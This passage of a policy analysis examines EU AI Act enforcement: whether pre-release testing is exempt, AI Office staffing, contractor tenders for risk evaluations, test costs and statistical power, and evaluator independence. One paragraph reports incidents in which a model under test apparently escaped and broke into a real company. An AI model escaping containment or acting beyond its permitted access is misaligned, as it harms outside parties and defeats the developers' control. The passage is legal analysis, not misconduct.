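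The Commission told Soares that the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the large pre-training run. People familiar with the inquiries told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures to assess risk during internal research.

The wording of the exclusion offers some support to both sides. It does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and a model that breaks into a real company is plainly operating in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, and an accidental escape fits that definition poorly. The implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market, which suggests that the Commission expects to act before some releases. This is only weak support for its power to do so, because an implementing regulation cannot widen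 the Act.

The exclusion for activity before release would also be hard to apply to the test if OpenAI had already placed one of the two models, its flagship Sol, on the EU market when the incident happened. Developers were ranking Sol on a public leaderboard that same month.

Even if the exclusion protects everything a developer does in the laboratory, the developer must have an adequate risk assessment once it releases the model. The Commission could then demand the marks from the pre-release tests, recompute the intervals and test the released model itself. The dispute over the exclusion therefore matters much less for safety claims about released models than for claims about models that a company uses only internally, which would stay out of the Commission's reach because they are never released.

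### Staff and contractors

The AI Office has few people for this work. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* cites a parliamentary answer saying that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. The Next Web counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates advanced models. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports 71 staff in the safety and compliance units together, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027. Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

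Legal powers may help the Commission get access to models more than extra staff would. The EU spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June. Since August, a company that refuses access has risked a fine.

Contractors build much of the testing material. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9.08 million tender with six lots, five of which cover particular risks, including weapons, cyberattack, loss of control and manipulation. According to the copy of the tender notice in AuftragSelect's *artificial intelligence act*, the winners develop risk scenarios, thresholds and evaluation tools that stay private to the Commission. The research organisation FAR.AI leads a consortium that will supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according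 to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*.

The thresholds could be the most useful part if the Commission published them and kept only the questions private, because they would provide the fixed outside standard that the Code lacks.

The budget limits how precise the tests can be. An average lot is worth about €1.5 million. If a realistic hacking task takes a specialist 20 hours to build at €100 an hour, 400 tasks would cost €800,000, more than half the lot's value, before anyone has tested a model. Building 100 tasks would cost €200,000, but a model with a true success rate of 55% would then score statistically significantly above the 50% tier only about a quarter of the time.

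The small pool of experts could also make it harder to find independent evaluators. SecureBio, which tested GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI released it, has announced that it belongs to the FAR.AI consortium (SecureBio, 2026). To appoint SecureBio to evaluate an OpenAI model, the Commission would have to consider any contract between SecureBio and OpenAI from at least the previous 12 months. Excluding everyone who has worked with a developer would leave few people who know how to test these models, so the Commission will probably have to accept some past ties and disclose them.
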